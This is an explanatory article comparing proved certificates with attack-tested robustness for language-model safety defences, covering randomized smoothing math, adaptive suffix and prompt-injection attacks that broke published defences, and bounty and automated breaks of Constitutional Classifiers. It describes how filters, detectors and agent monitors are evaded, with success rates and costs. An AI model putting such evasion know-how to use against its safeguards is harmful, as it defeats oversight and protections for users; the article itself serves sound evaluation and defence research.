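# Proved guarantees and tested robustness in defences for language models, and whether certification removes the need to retrain

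## What is the difference between a proved guarantee and a defence that has survived testing?

A large language model is a program that reads and continues text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding ways round that training. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards and obtains content the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in material that the model will process on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model leak information or take unauthorised actions.

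Developers can defend a model by retraining it, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put a wrapper around the model, such as a filter or a procedure that alters the input before the model receives it. One common wrapper contains a safety detector, a classifier (often itself a language model) that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The model or detector inside the wrapper is called the base model.

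There are two quite different grounds for trusting a defence. People may have attacked it and failed, or there may be a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Proofs are also attractive because many of them concern the wrapper around the model, so a developer might hope to get one without retraining.

### One prompt and its neighbours

Suppose a restaurant's chat assistant must not reveal what is in the sauce, and a detector screens incoming messages. The detector correctly flags the message *Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce* as harmful. An attacker then changes the message to try to get it past the detector.

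Any guarantee has to specify exactly which altered inputs it covers. These inputs are its perturbation set. If each of the eight words is one token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the set has about 400,000 members when the attacker may replace one token, and about 70 billion when the attacker may replace up to two.

An attacker can also add tokens and leave the original ones in place. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers three sets of such attacks. In the suffix set, the added tokens come at the end (*Tell me the secret ingredient in the sauce purple ladder Tuesday*). In the insertion set, they form one block anywhere in the message. In the infusion set, they may be scattered throughout it (*Tell purple me the secret ladder ingredient in Tuesday the sauce*). A guarantee for suffixes alone does not cover the same three words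 placed in the middle.

### What each claim asserts

Write x for the original message, S(x) for its perturbation set and F for the defended system, so that F(x) is the verdict. Testers who try m attacks end up with altered messages x₁, …, xₘ, and if the defence survives they can assert:

F(xᵢ) = harmful, for i = 1, …, m.

A certificate is a proof of something much larger:

F(x′) = harmful, for every x′ in S(x).

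More generally, a certificate proves that the output stays the same, or stays safe, across the whole perturbation set. More testing can't establish this in practice because there are too many perturbations to check. At a thousand messages per second, checking every two-word replacement in the sauce message would take more than two years, and allowing a third replacement would take more than 200,000 years. A proof must instead use some property of how the system computes its verdict. For language models, that property usually comes from randomized smoothing, which runs the base model on many randomly altered copies of the input and aggregates the answers.

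Where the perturbation set grows with a number d, such as the number of replaced tokens, the certified radius is the largest d for which the certificate holds. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) states the task as a minimization, which finds the lowest score the defended system could give to any input within distance d of the original and certifies the input if that score reaches a threshold τ. Say the detector scores the sauce message 0.93 for harmfulness and flags anything from 0.5 upwards. If a proof shows that no two replacements can bring the score below 0.5, but there is no proof for three, the certified radius is 2, although the detector may still withstand three.

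### Bounds from two sides

Among 100 harmful prompts, each with a perturbation set, a prompt is robust if the detector catches every member of its set. The defence's worst-case robustness, R, is the share of prompts that are robust, and it is normally unknown.

An attack that breaks 30 of the prompts has produced 30 counterexamples, so R is at most 70%. It could be far lower, since the search may have missed a working change to some of the other 70. A certification method that succeeds on 45 prompts has ruled out counterexamples for those 45, so R is at least 45%. It could be higher, since a method can fail to prove something that is true. Putting the two together:

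share certified ≤ R ≤ share that withstood the attack.

The right-hand quantity is the empirical robustness. For the 25 prompts in the gap the matter is simply open.

A defence can appear far more robust in testing than it is. Chen and colleagues ran a strong attack, with a budget of 20 added tokens, against defences that randomly alter the input, and measured over 60% robustness. They think the true figure should be quite low, because 20 tokens are enough to make a detector classify a harmful query as safe. They attribute the high measurement to the randomness, which they say obstructed the attack's search without removing the inputs that defeat the defences.

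The tightness of the upper bound depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit queries and observe the results, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attack, which NIST classes as white-box, is designed or optimized with knowledge of the defence it faces. A black-box attacker should do no better than an adaptive white-box one, so an adaptive white-box test gives a lower and more informative upper bound on R. Testers have often skipped such tests, and NIST notes a history of defences that researchers published after relatively weak tests and that stronger attacks then broke. A certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge, because it covers every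 member of the perturbation set no matter how the attacker found it.

Attack studies mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. If each prompt gets one attempt, empirical robustness is 100% minus this rate. Two things make this number harder to interpret than it looks.

An attack's chance of success depends on the number of tries. If each try has a 1% chance of working and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a distribution to these per-prompt probabilities to predict success over many tries from a few measurements. They found that models that look robust in a standard evaluation can quickly become less robust under repeated sampling.

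The other is who decides that an attack succeeded. For open-ended answers, researchers usually use another language model as the "judge". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes judges that reward politeness and formatting over safety and that do worse on jailbreak attempts or on answers from unfamiliar models. In the inequality above, failed attacks bound R from above only if the recorded successes are real. If a judge counts harmless answers as successes, measured robustness falls, possibly below the true value, in which case it is no longer an upper bound. A certificate has a related weakness, because it proves that a detector's verdict won't change, which is worth little if the verdict was wrong.

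### Three meanings of "certified"

So far "certified" has meant a worst-case guarantee over a perturbation set around one input. The procedure of Kumar and colleagues gives such a guarantee. If their safety filter flags a prompt, the full procedure also flags it when any sequence of up to d tokens is added, including sequences that no attack has yet produced. The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making a safe prompt look harmful, though Kumar and colleagues see little point in such an attack.

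Other papers use "guarantee" for a conclusion that depends on an assumption about how attacks behave. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that an adversarial suffix stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested suffixes on two small models and found that their success rate falls gradually as more characters change, instead of dropping to zero. The theorem can be correct and still not apply, because an attacker can use a suffix that violates the assumption.

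A third group of papers certifies a failure rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to define a probability distribution over prompts, draw N prompts from it independently, count the k on which the model behaves well, and compute a confidence interval for the true rate of good behaviour. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) extends this method to whole conversations, treated as sequences of related queries.

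In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how readily five openly available models reveal e-mail addresses from a leaked corporate archive. They drew 300 random combinations of an ordinary request for an address and an adversarial system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). For each combination, their software explored the model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and computed guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the chance of a leak. They counted a prompt as risky if the lower bound exceeded 10%. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution they sampled from are risky.

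That certifies bad behaviour, so "certified" does not necessarily mean "safe". By contrast, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proves upper limits on the risk of unsafe output. It tests them with the limit set at 0.10, using a separate guard model to score whether outputs are unsafe.

Neither result covers the worst prompt. In the sauce example, suppose that a tester draws 300 messages uniformly from the 70 billion two-word replacements and the detector flags all 300. The tester may conclude, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most about 1% of the set. That still allows about 700 million missed messages, and an attacker needs only one. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) states this point formally: for any error rate above zero, there is a setting in which a monitor stays within that rate on average but fails every time against an attacker who aims for the rare case.

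Chaudhary and colleagues would answer that local failures are inevitable in such a large input space, so statistical certification is the strongest guarantee available for a deployed system. This seems right for comparing models or estimating what a population of users will encounter. It is much less convincing when an adversary chooses the input, because the adversary isn't sampling from the tester's distribution. Failures are also not inevitable within a small perturbation set around a single prompt, where the proof by Kumar and colleagues rules them out.

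### Choosing the set for text

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where there is a natural perturbation set. The attacker may change each pixel by a small amount, and a common limit is 8 steps on a scale of 255. No change of that size turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the right answer is the same across the whole set, and any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake.

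Counting edits does not do the same for text. Changing one word of the sauce message can turn it into *Spare me the secret ingredient in the sauce*, which means the opposite, yet a certificate with radius 1 would guarantee that the detector flags this too. *What does the cook put in the sauce that the menu leaves out?* makes the forbidden request but lies far outside any small radius. NIST cites a real case of the same mismatch, in which a chatbot that blocked a forbidden word gave the information when the word was drawn in keyboard characters, a prompt with the same meaning but almost no matching text.

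A larger radius isn't always better. As the radius grows, the set eventually includes messages that really are harmless, and a detector that flagged all of them would be broken. The designer also can't assume, as is common with images, that an attack has to be hard to notice. Kumar and colleagues point out that a user who wants a harmful answer has no reason to hide the strange text.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the difficulty is more fundamental than the choice of distance. Their first argument is that "harmful output", unlike misclassification, has no definition, so researchers rely on a judge model to decide what counts as harmful, which makes the evaluation circular. A defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can then score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses.

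Their second argument is that the space of possible jailbreaks has no principled boundary. With images, limiting pixel changes made sense because the correct answer depended on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. In a jailbreak, the model should never produce the harmful content, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. Counting any input that yields harmful text as an attack is too broad, because it includes a prompt that supplies the text and asks the model to repeat it. Without a defined goal or a bounded attack space, they see "little hope" of building defences on principled foundations.

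Rando and colleagues also report three objections to their view. The first is that the field may only have moved from toy problems to the real one. The second is that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than adversarial images, because a defence need only prevent certain outputs and needn't get every input right. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The third is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. They partly accept this, but they distinguish fewer failures on average from robustness in the worst case, where they see hardly any progress.

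I̶t is tempting to read this as a case against certificates for language models, but their own advice points the other way.

For scientific work they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems that people can study rigorously, as they did with the pixel limit for images. "Any replacement of up to d tokens" is such a problem, but it is not a minimum requirement for robustness as the pixel limit is. An image classifier that fails under invisible changes is plainly not robust, whereas a detector is right to change its verdict on *Spare me the secret ingredient in the sauce*, because the replaced tokens have changed the meaning of the request. Sets of added tokens come closer to a minimum requirement because they leave the original request intact, although a long enough suffix can change what that request means.

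## How much does surviving attacks show?

Chen and colleagues measured how much a defence's score depends on what the attacker knows about it. They tried 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, on three small open models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker could append 20 tokens to each request. In the black-box runs, the attacker searched for a suffix that worked on the undefended model, and the researchers then tried it on the defended one. In the white-box runs, the attacker searched for a suffix that worked on the complete defended system.

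Four of the defences are deterministic, meaning they treat the same input the same way every time. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model assigns a very low probability, such as the gibberish that suffix searches tend to produce. The other three add text to the prompt. ICD adds examples of refusals, Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and PAT adds a prefix that its developers optimized against attacks.

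Three more defences are randomized. Substitution noise replaces each token with a different random token, here with a probability of 25%. Masking noise hides tokens at the same rate. In both, another model repairs the text before the language model answers it. The third defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters.

The table gives the percentage of requests that the models refused under I²-GCG, an attack that Chen and colleagues built for this evaluation. Each cell lists the results for Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-3, in that order.

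| Defence | Attacker without access to the defence | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 98 / 70 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ICD | 96 / 94 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Self-reminder | 86 / 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| PAT | 86 / 98 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
| Substitution noise | 92 / 100 / 100 | 82 / 86 / 82 |
| Masking noise | 86 / 100 / 100 | 86 / 88 / 80 |
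| SmoothLLM | not tested | 62 / 68 / 64 |

Chen and colleagues ran five other black-box attacks. Across all six, the deterministic defences scored above 90% in 52 of 72 combinations of defence, model and attack. This was partly due to the models themselves, since undefended Llama-2 refused every request under one of the six attacks. Against an informed attacker, the same defences scored 0% in eleven of twelve cases and 2% in the other. For the perplexity filter on Vicuna, the black-box run gave an upper bound of 98% on worst-case robustness, which was correct but almost useless, since the white-box run lowered the bound to zero.

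The judge behind these percentages only searched each answer for phrases from a fixed list of refusals. An answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack even if it was nonsense, and an answer that apologized and then complied counted as a success for the defence. So 0% means that the models stopped refusing, not that they gave useful harmful answers to all 50 requests. Rando and colleagues note that many judges also count nonsense as a successful attack. That fault can hardly explain the whole fall from 98% to 0%, though, because the same judge scored both columns.

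### Faults in the test

A tester with full access can still overestimate a defence's robustness. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by changing one component of their own attack at a time. On Llama-3 with the perplexity filter, and with a limit of 100 search steps, the full attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests, averaged over three runs. When they optimized the suffix against the model but not the filter, success fell to 8.0%, so a tester using that setup would have reported the defence as 92% robust.

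Another fault, much easier to overlook, arises in tokenization. The search works on tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the system's tokenizer splits into tokens again. If the search chose *lad* and *der* as separate tokens, the tokenizer may merge them into *ladder*, so the model receives an input the attacker never tried. Without a check for this, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

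White-box access mainly provides a few things, and one of them is gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Adding gradients to the search lowered the attack's average success rate to 42.7%. The three runs had success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, so a tester who ran the attack once could have reported a robustness of 18% or 96%. Starting every search from the same initial suffix, instead of the one that had worked on the previous request, cut success to 36.0%. Raising the limit to 500 steps brought the attack without either change to 99.3%.

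The defence was the same in all of these runs. Mistakes in an attack usually make the defence look better, and the testers often built the defence themselves, so they have little reason to look for such mistakes.

### Randomness can hide a weakness

The randomized defences kept scores of 62% to 88% even against an attacker with full access. Chen and colleagues call these scores loose bounds because of how the attack searches. At each step, it compares up to 512 candidate changes to the suffix and keeps the best. One run per candidate is enough to rank them against a deterministic defence, but a randomized defence damages a different selection of tokens on each run, so a good candidate can score worse than a bad one by chance.

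Suppose a change to the suffix would raise its chance of success from 10% to 12%. The attacker needs nearly 4,000 runs of each version to detect this reliably from successes and failures alone, and the search depends on many such comparisons. The search may therefore stall even when an attacker with more computing power or a better method might succeed.

The black-box results give some reason to suspect this. On Vicuna, substitution noise scored 82% against the informed suffix attack but only 16% against ICA, an attack that places examples of compliant answers in the prompt and needs no knowledge of the defence. Vicuna scored 66% against ICA without the defence, so the defence seems to have made the model more vulnerable to that attack. The 82% and 16% are not directly comparable, because ICA is not limited to a 20-token suffix and the two scores therefore concern different perturbation sets.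 The judge may also account for part of the difference, since noise can garble a request so badly that the model has nothing to refuse. Still, it would be unwise to read the 82% as a general measure of safety.

Chen and colleagues' own argument, that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful query look safe, seems weaker. Their example of such a suffix is "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". A detector that labels a message with this suffix safe is arguably right, since a model that obeyed the suffix would refuse, and their judge would score that as a success for the defence.

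Nobody has produced the missing attacks, so the 82% is only an upper bound. Chen and colleagues therefore turn to proofs, but when the attacker may change any part of a short request, their certificates for token noise cover an average of only one or two replaced tokens.

### Twelve published defences

Chen and colleagues used one main attack on small models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to break it. They drew on gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model suggests changes to a prompt, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so their results do not depend on crude automated judging. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the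 original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text in a prompt with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. An adaptive search, which adjusts its attacks to the defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

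Three of the 12 defences retrain the model on examples of attacks, and they did no better:

- MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search reached 96%.
- StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.
- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate test of Circuit Breakers, in which Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success on both released models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Retraining alone therefore doesn't make a model robust against an informed attacker. Nasr and colleagues report that training has worked better on images when developers optimize new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed collection. The resulting robustness holds for the kinds of attack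 used in training, but not necessarily for others.

Separate detectors, which don't change the model's weights, also failed. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office instructions, so a detector could not catch them without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

MELON is a defence that runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

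The human participants also did better than the automated search, collectively succeeding in every scenario of a subset where the search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In their own tests, they assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and asked whether each defence could be broken at all, so the results show little about how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

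More recent tests of prompt-injection defences have mostly had similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

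Progent also puts the decision outside the model, in a deterministic gate. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked the part that uses a language model to update the gate's policy, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These are still test results, but a fixed rule in code is much easier to reason about than a model's judgement.

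### What a defence is worth if it can be broken

Most attackers don't have the model's weights or the defence's code. Chen and colleagues say that a score of 0% in their white-box test doesn't make a defence useless in practice, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one limited layer that stops unsophisticated attacks. A company that runs a model on its own servers mainly needs to know how much time, skill and money breaking the defence takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, could still jailbreak every leading model, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

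The best-documented deployed defence is Constitutional Classifiers, a system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and use a language model to generate example prompts and answers from it. They train separate classifiers on these examples to screen the guarded model's inputs and outputs, without changing that model's weights. The system is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

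Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two rounds of human testing. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then tested a cheaper version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

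The second round was a public demonstration in February 2025, with 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demonstration made attacks easier because participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers while it ran. Those points are fair, but an assessment on the fifth day would still have found that nobody had succeeded.

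*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe that needs little compute reads the guarded model's internal activations to screen all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines the question and answer together. In a month of trial operation on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to compute. These large practical improvements remove much of the old objection that strong filters use too much compute or annoy users too much to be deployed.

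The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate, 0.005 per thousand attempts, with 0.019 per thousand for the older system, which had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. But one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the old system's rate.

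A defence can survive a bounty programme and still be open to universal jailbreaks. Participants submitted 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system without finding one jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

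In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first fully automated break of Constitutional Classifiers. The attack was strictly black-box, since the attackers learned only whether each input was blocked. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that it raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. The score measures how many specific technical details an answer contains. The run cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. A similar run against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.6% for about $210.

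The attack was harder to carry out than these prices suggest. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The attack also triggered the classifiers so often that an ordinary account would probably have been banned, but the accounts used to test OpenAI's system were exempt from bans. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, because it doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough. Limited access does protect a system, but much of that protection comes from monitoring accounts.

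### The cost of keeping up

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that universal jailbreaks will probably be found eventually despite its classifiers, and that it aims to make them require extensive resources and to detect them quickly. It describes the classifiers as one layer of defence alongside access controls, safety training of the model and later monitoring.

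That statement followed a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls three days after the model's release. Anthropic suspended access for all users. The company maintains that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Access returned on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

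The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker who reads about the update can look for another. Each such repair requires more training of the classifier, though not of the model it guards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a larger revision. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which sent many harmless questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The revision cut diverted biology queries by about 85%.

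Developers also have work to do when they replace the guarded model. The probe in the newer system reads that particular model's activations, so they have to fit it again for the replacement. They also have to decide again how much harmless traffic to block. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that area, but still reduced mistaken blocks below their level at Fable 5's launch.

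## How does randomized smoothing produce a certificate for any model?

Proving something about a large neural network directly is usually infeasible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new system around the network and proving a guarantee about that system. The proof depends only on the rule for adding noise, which the designer chose, and one number the designer can measure.

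### Averaging over noisy copies

Let f be the base model, here a detector with f(z) = 1 if it labels the text z harmful and f(z) = 0 if it labels it safe. The noise is a rule that turns a message x into a random copy z with a known probability p(z|x). The smoothed model averages the detector's votes over all possible copies:

g(x) = Σ p(z|x) · f(z), summed over every z.

On the unattacked message, this average is the clean vote share, p_A. The smoothed model flags a message if g is at least the threshold τ.

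Averaging helps because a small change to the message has a limited effect on which copies are likely. Suppose the noise hides each word of the sauce message with probability one half, and an attacker replaces *secret* with *purple*. Half the copies hide that word, and those copies are the same for both messages. The bare detector may give opposite verdicts on the two messages, but the two averages share the votes from those copies.

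### The worst model with the same votes

The designer wants a lower bound on g(x′), the vote share after the attack, and knows p_A but almost nothing else about f. So the designer considers every function h with values between 0 and 1 that has the same clean vote share, and looks for the one that loses most when x becomes x′:

minimize Σ h(z) · p(z|x′), subject to Σ h(z) · p(z|x) = p_A.

The real detector is one of these functions. If even the worst of them stays above τ, the detector's average does too.

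The worst function has a vote share of p_A under x and the smallest possible share under x′, so it places its votes on copies that are likely under x and unlikely under x′. To construct it, the designer ranks the copies by the ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x) and assigns votes from the lowest ratio upwards until the share under x reaches p_A. If a group of tied copies would exceed that total, the designer takes only a fraction of the group. No other arrangement gives a lower share under x′, because moving weight from a copy with a higher ratio to one with a lower ratio always reduces that share.

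Chen and colleagues call this a fractional knapsack problem because it resembles filling a bag with the best-value items first. It is also a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents it that way. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) develops the version that groups copies with equal ratios, which makes the calculation practical for text.

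Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary has only eleven words. The noise keeps each word with probability 0.5 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other ten, so each particular replacement has probability 0.05. The attacker changes one word of an eight-word message from *secret* to *purple*. The noise treats the other seven positions identically in both messages, so only the changed position matters.

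| Word in that position of the copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *secret* | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| any of the nine other words | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| *purple* | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

If p_A is 0.97, the worst function votes "harmful" on every copy in the top two rows, which have a total probability of 0.95 under the original message, and on 40% of the bottom row, which adds the remaining 0.02. Under the altered message, the total probability of these votes is 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70. The attack can therefore lower the vote share from 0.97 to no lower than 0.70, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the message.

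Nobody can improve on the 0.70 bound without knowing more about the detector, because the function just built is consistent with everything observed and does fall to 0.70. The literature calls such a bound "tight". The calculation also didn't depend on the attacker's choice of word or position. With noise that treats all words and positions alike, every replacement of d tokens has the same bound, so one short calculation covers all 70 billion two-word replacements.

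### Gaussian noise and the radius for images

The method began with images. An image is a list of numbers, so the designer can add a little random noise to each one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues averaged a network's scores over repeated draws of noise. They bounded the change in the average with tools from differential privacy, a theory for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Their bound was valid but loose, and Cohen and colleagues later replaced it with the exact worst case.

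The noise is Gaussian, so the amounts added follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The size of an attack is its ℓ₂ distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by about 8/255 each.

For this noise, the ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x) depends only on how far z lies in the direction from x towards x′. The worst classifier therefore divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and votes for the right class only on the side away from x′. To have a vote share of p_A at x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The attack moves the image a distance r towards that boundary, which leaves

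g(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

With two classes and a majority vote, the right-hand side stays above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues also use an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's vote share, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For a yes/no decision with a threshold τ other than 1/2, Delattre and colleagues give σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

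More noise increases the radius if p_A stays the same, but p_A usually falls because a noisier image is harder to recognize. The same tradeoff arises with every kind of noise for text.

### Hiding tokens

We can't add 0.3 to the word *sauce*, so text needs a different kind of noise. Masking noise replaces each token with a visible mark, independently with probability β.

Suppose the attacker has replaced d tokens. The chance that the noise hides all d of them is β^d, and in that case nobody can tell from the copy which message it came from. The proof divides the clean vote share into two parts:

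p_A = (harmful votes on copies that hide all d changed positions) + (harmful votes on all other copies).

The first term is the same for x and x′. The second is at most 1 − β^d, the probability of drawing such a copy. Even if the attack destroys every vote in the second term, the first survives, so

g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

Chen and colleagues show that this bound is also tight. The worst-case detector votes "harmful" whenever its input includes one of the original tokens that the attacker will replace, and otherwise votes "harmful" as rarely as p_A permits.

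Requiring the right-hand side to reach τ and solving for d gives the certified radius, the largest whole number d with

d ≤ log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β.

The table gives this radius for a clean vote share of 0.99.

| Share of tokens hidden (β) | Radius with τ = 0.5 | Radius with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 tokens | 26 tokens |
| 0.7 | 1 token | 7 tokens |
| 0.5 | none | 4 tokens |

With a majority threshold, the lower bound must stay above 0.5. At β = 0.9, replacing six tokens lowers it to 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.52, which still passes, but replacing a seventh lowers it to 0.47. At β = 0.7, the bound is 0.69 after one replacement and 0.48 after two. At β = 0.5, a single replacement lowers it to 0.49.

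Lowering the threshold increases every radius, so Delattre and colleagues use a threshold far below one half for safety filters. This also causes more false alarms, since a detector with τ = 0.05 flags a harmless message if one copy in twenty looks harmful.

The result in the top row would be hard to achieve. At β = 0.9 the noise hides nine tokens in ten on average, and the sauce message has only eight, so 43% of its copies are blank. A detector that calls a blank message safe can't have a clean vote share above 0.57 on it. To reach a p_A of 0.99 at this noise level, such a detector would need a message of at least 44 tokens, and would still have to recognize the harmful request from about a tenth of them.

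The proof compares the two messages position by position, so it covers only replacements. An inserted word shifts every later word by one place, so copies of the two messages no longer match. Chen and colleagues state that their certificates do not cover insertions or deletions.

### Replacing tokens at random

Substitution noise is the noise of the eleven-word example. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it turns a token into any particular other token with probability s = β/(V − 1). When the attacker replaces d tokens, Chen and colleagues group the copies by two counts: the number of changed positions where the copy differs from the original, i, and the number where it differs from the altered message, j. Under the original message, each group has the total probability

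C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i+j−d) · s^i · (1 − β)^(d−i),

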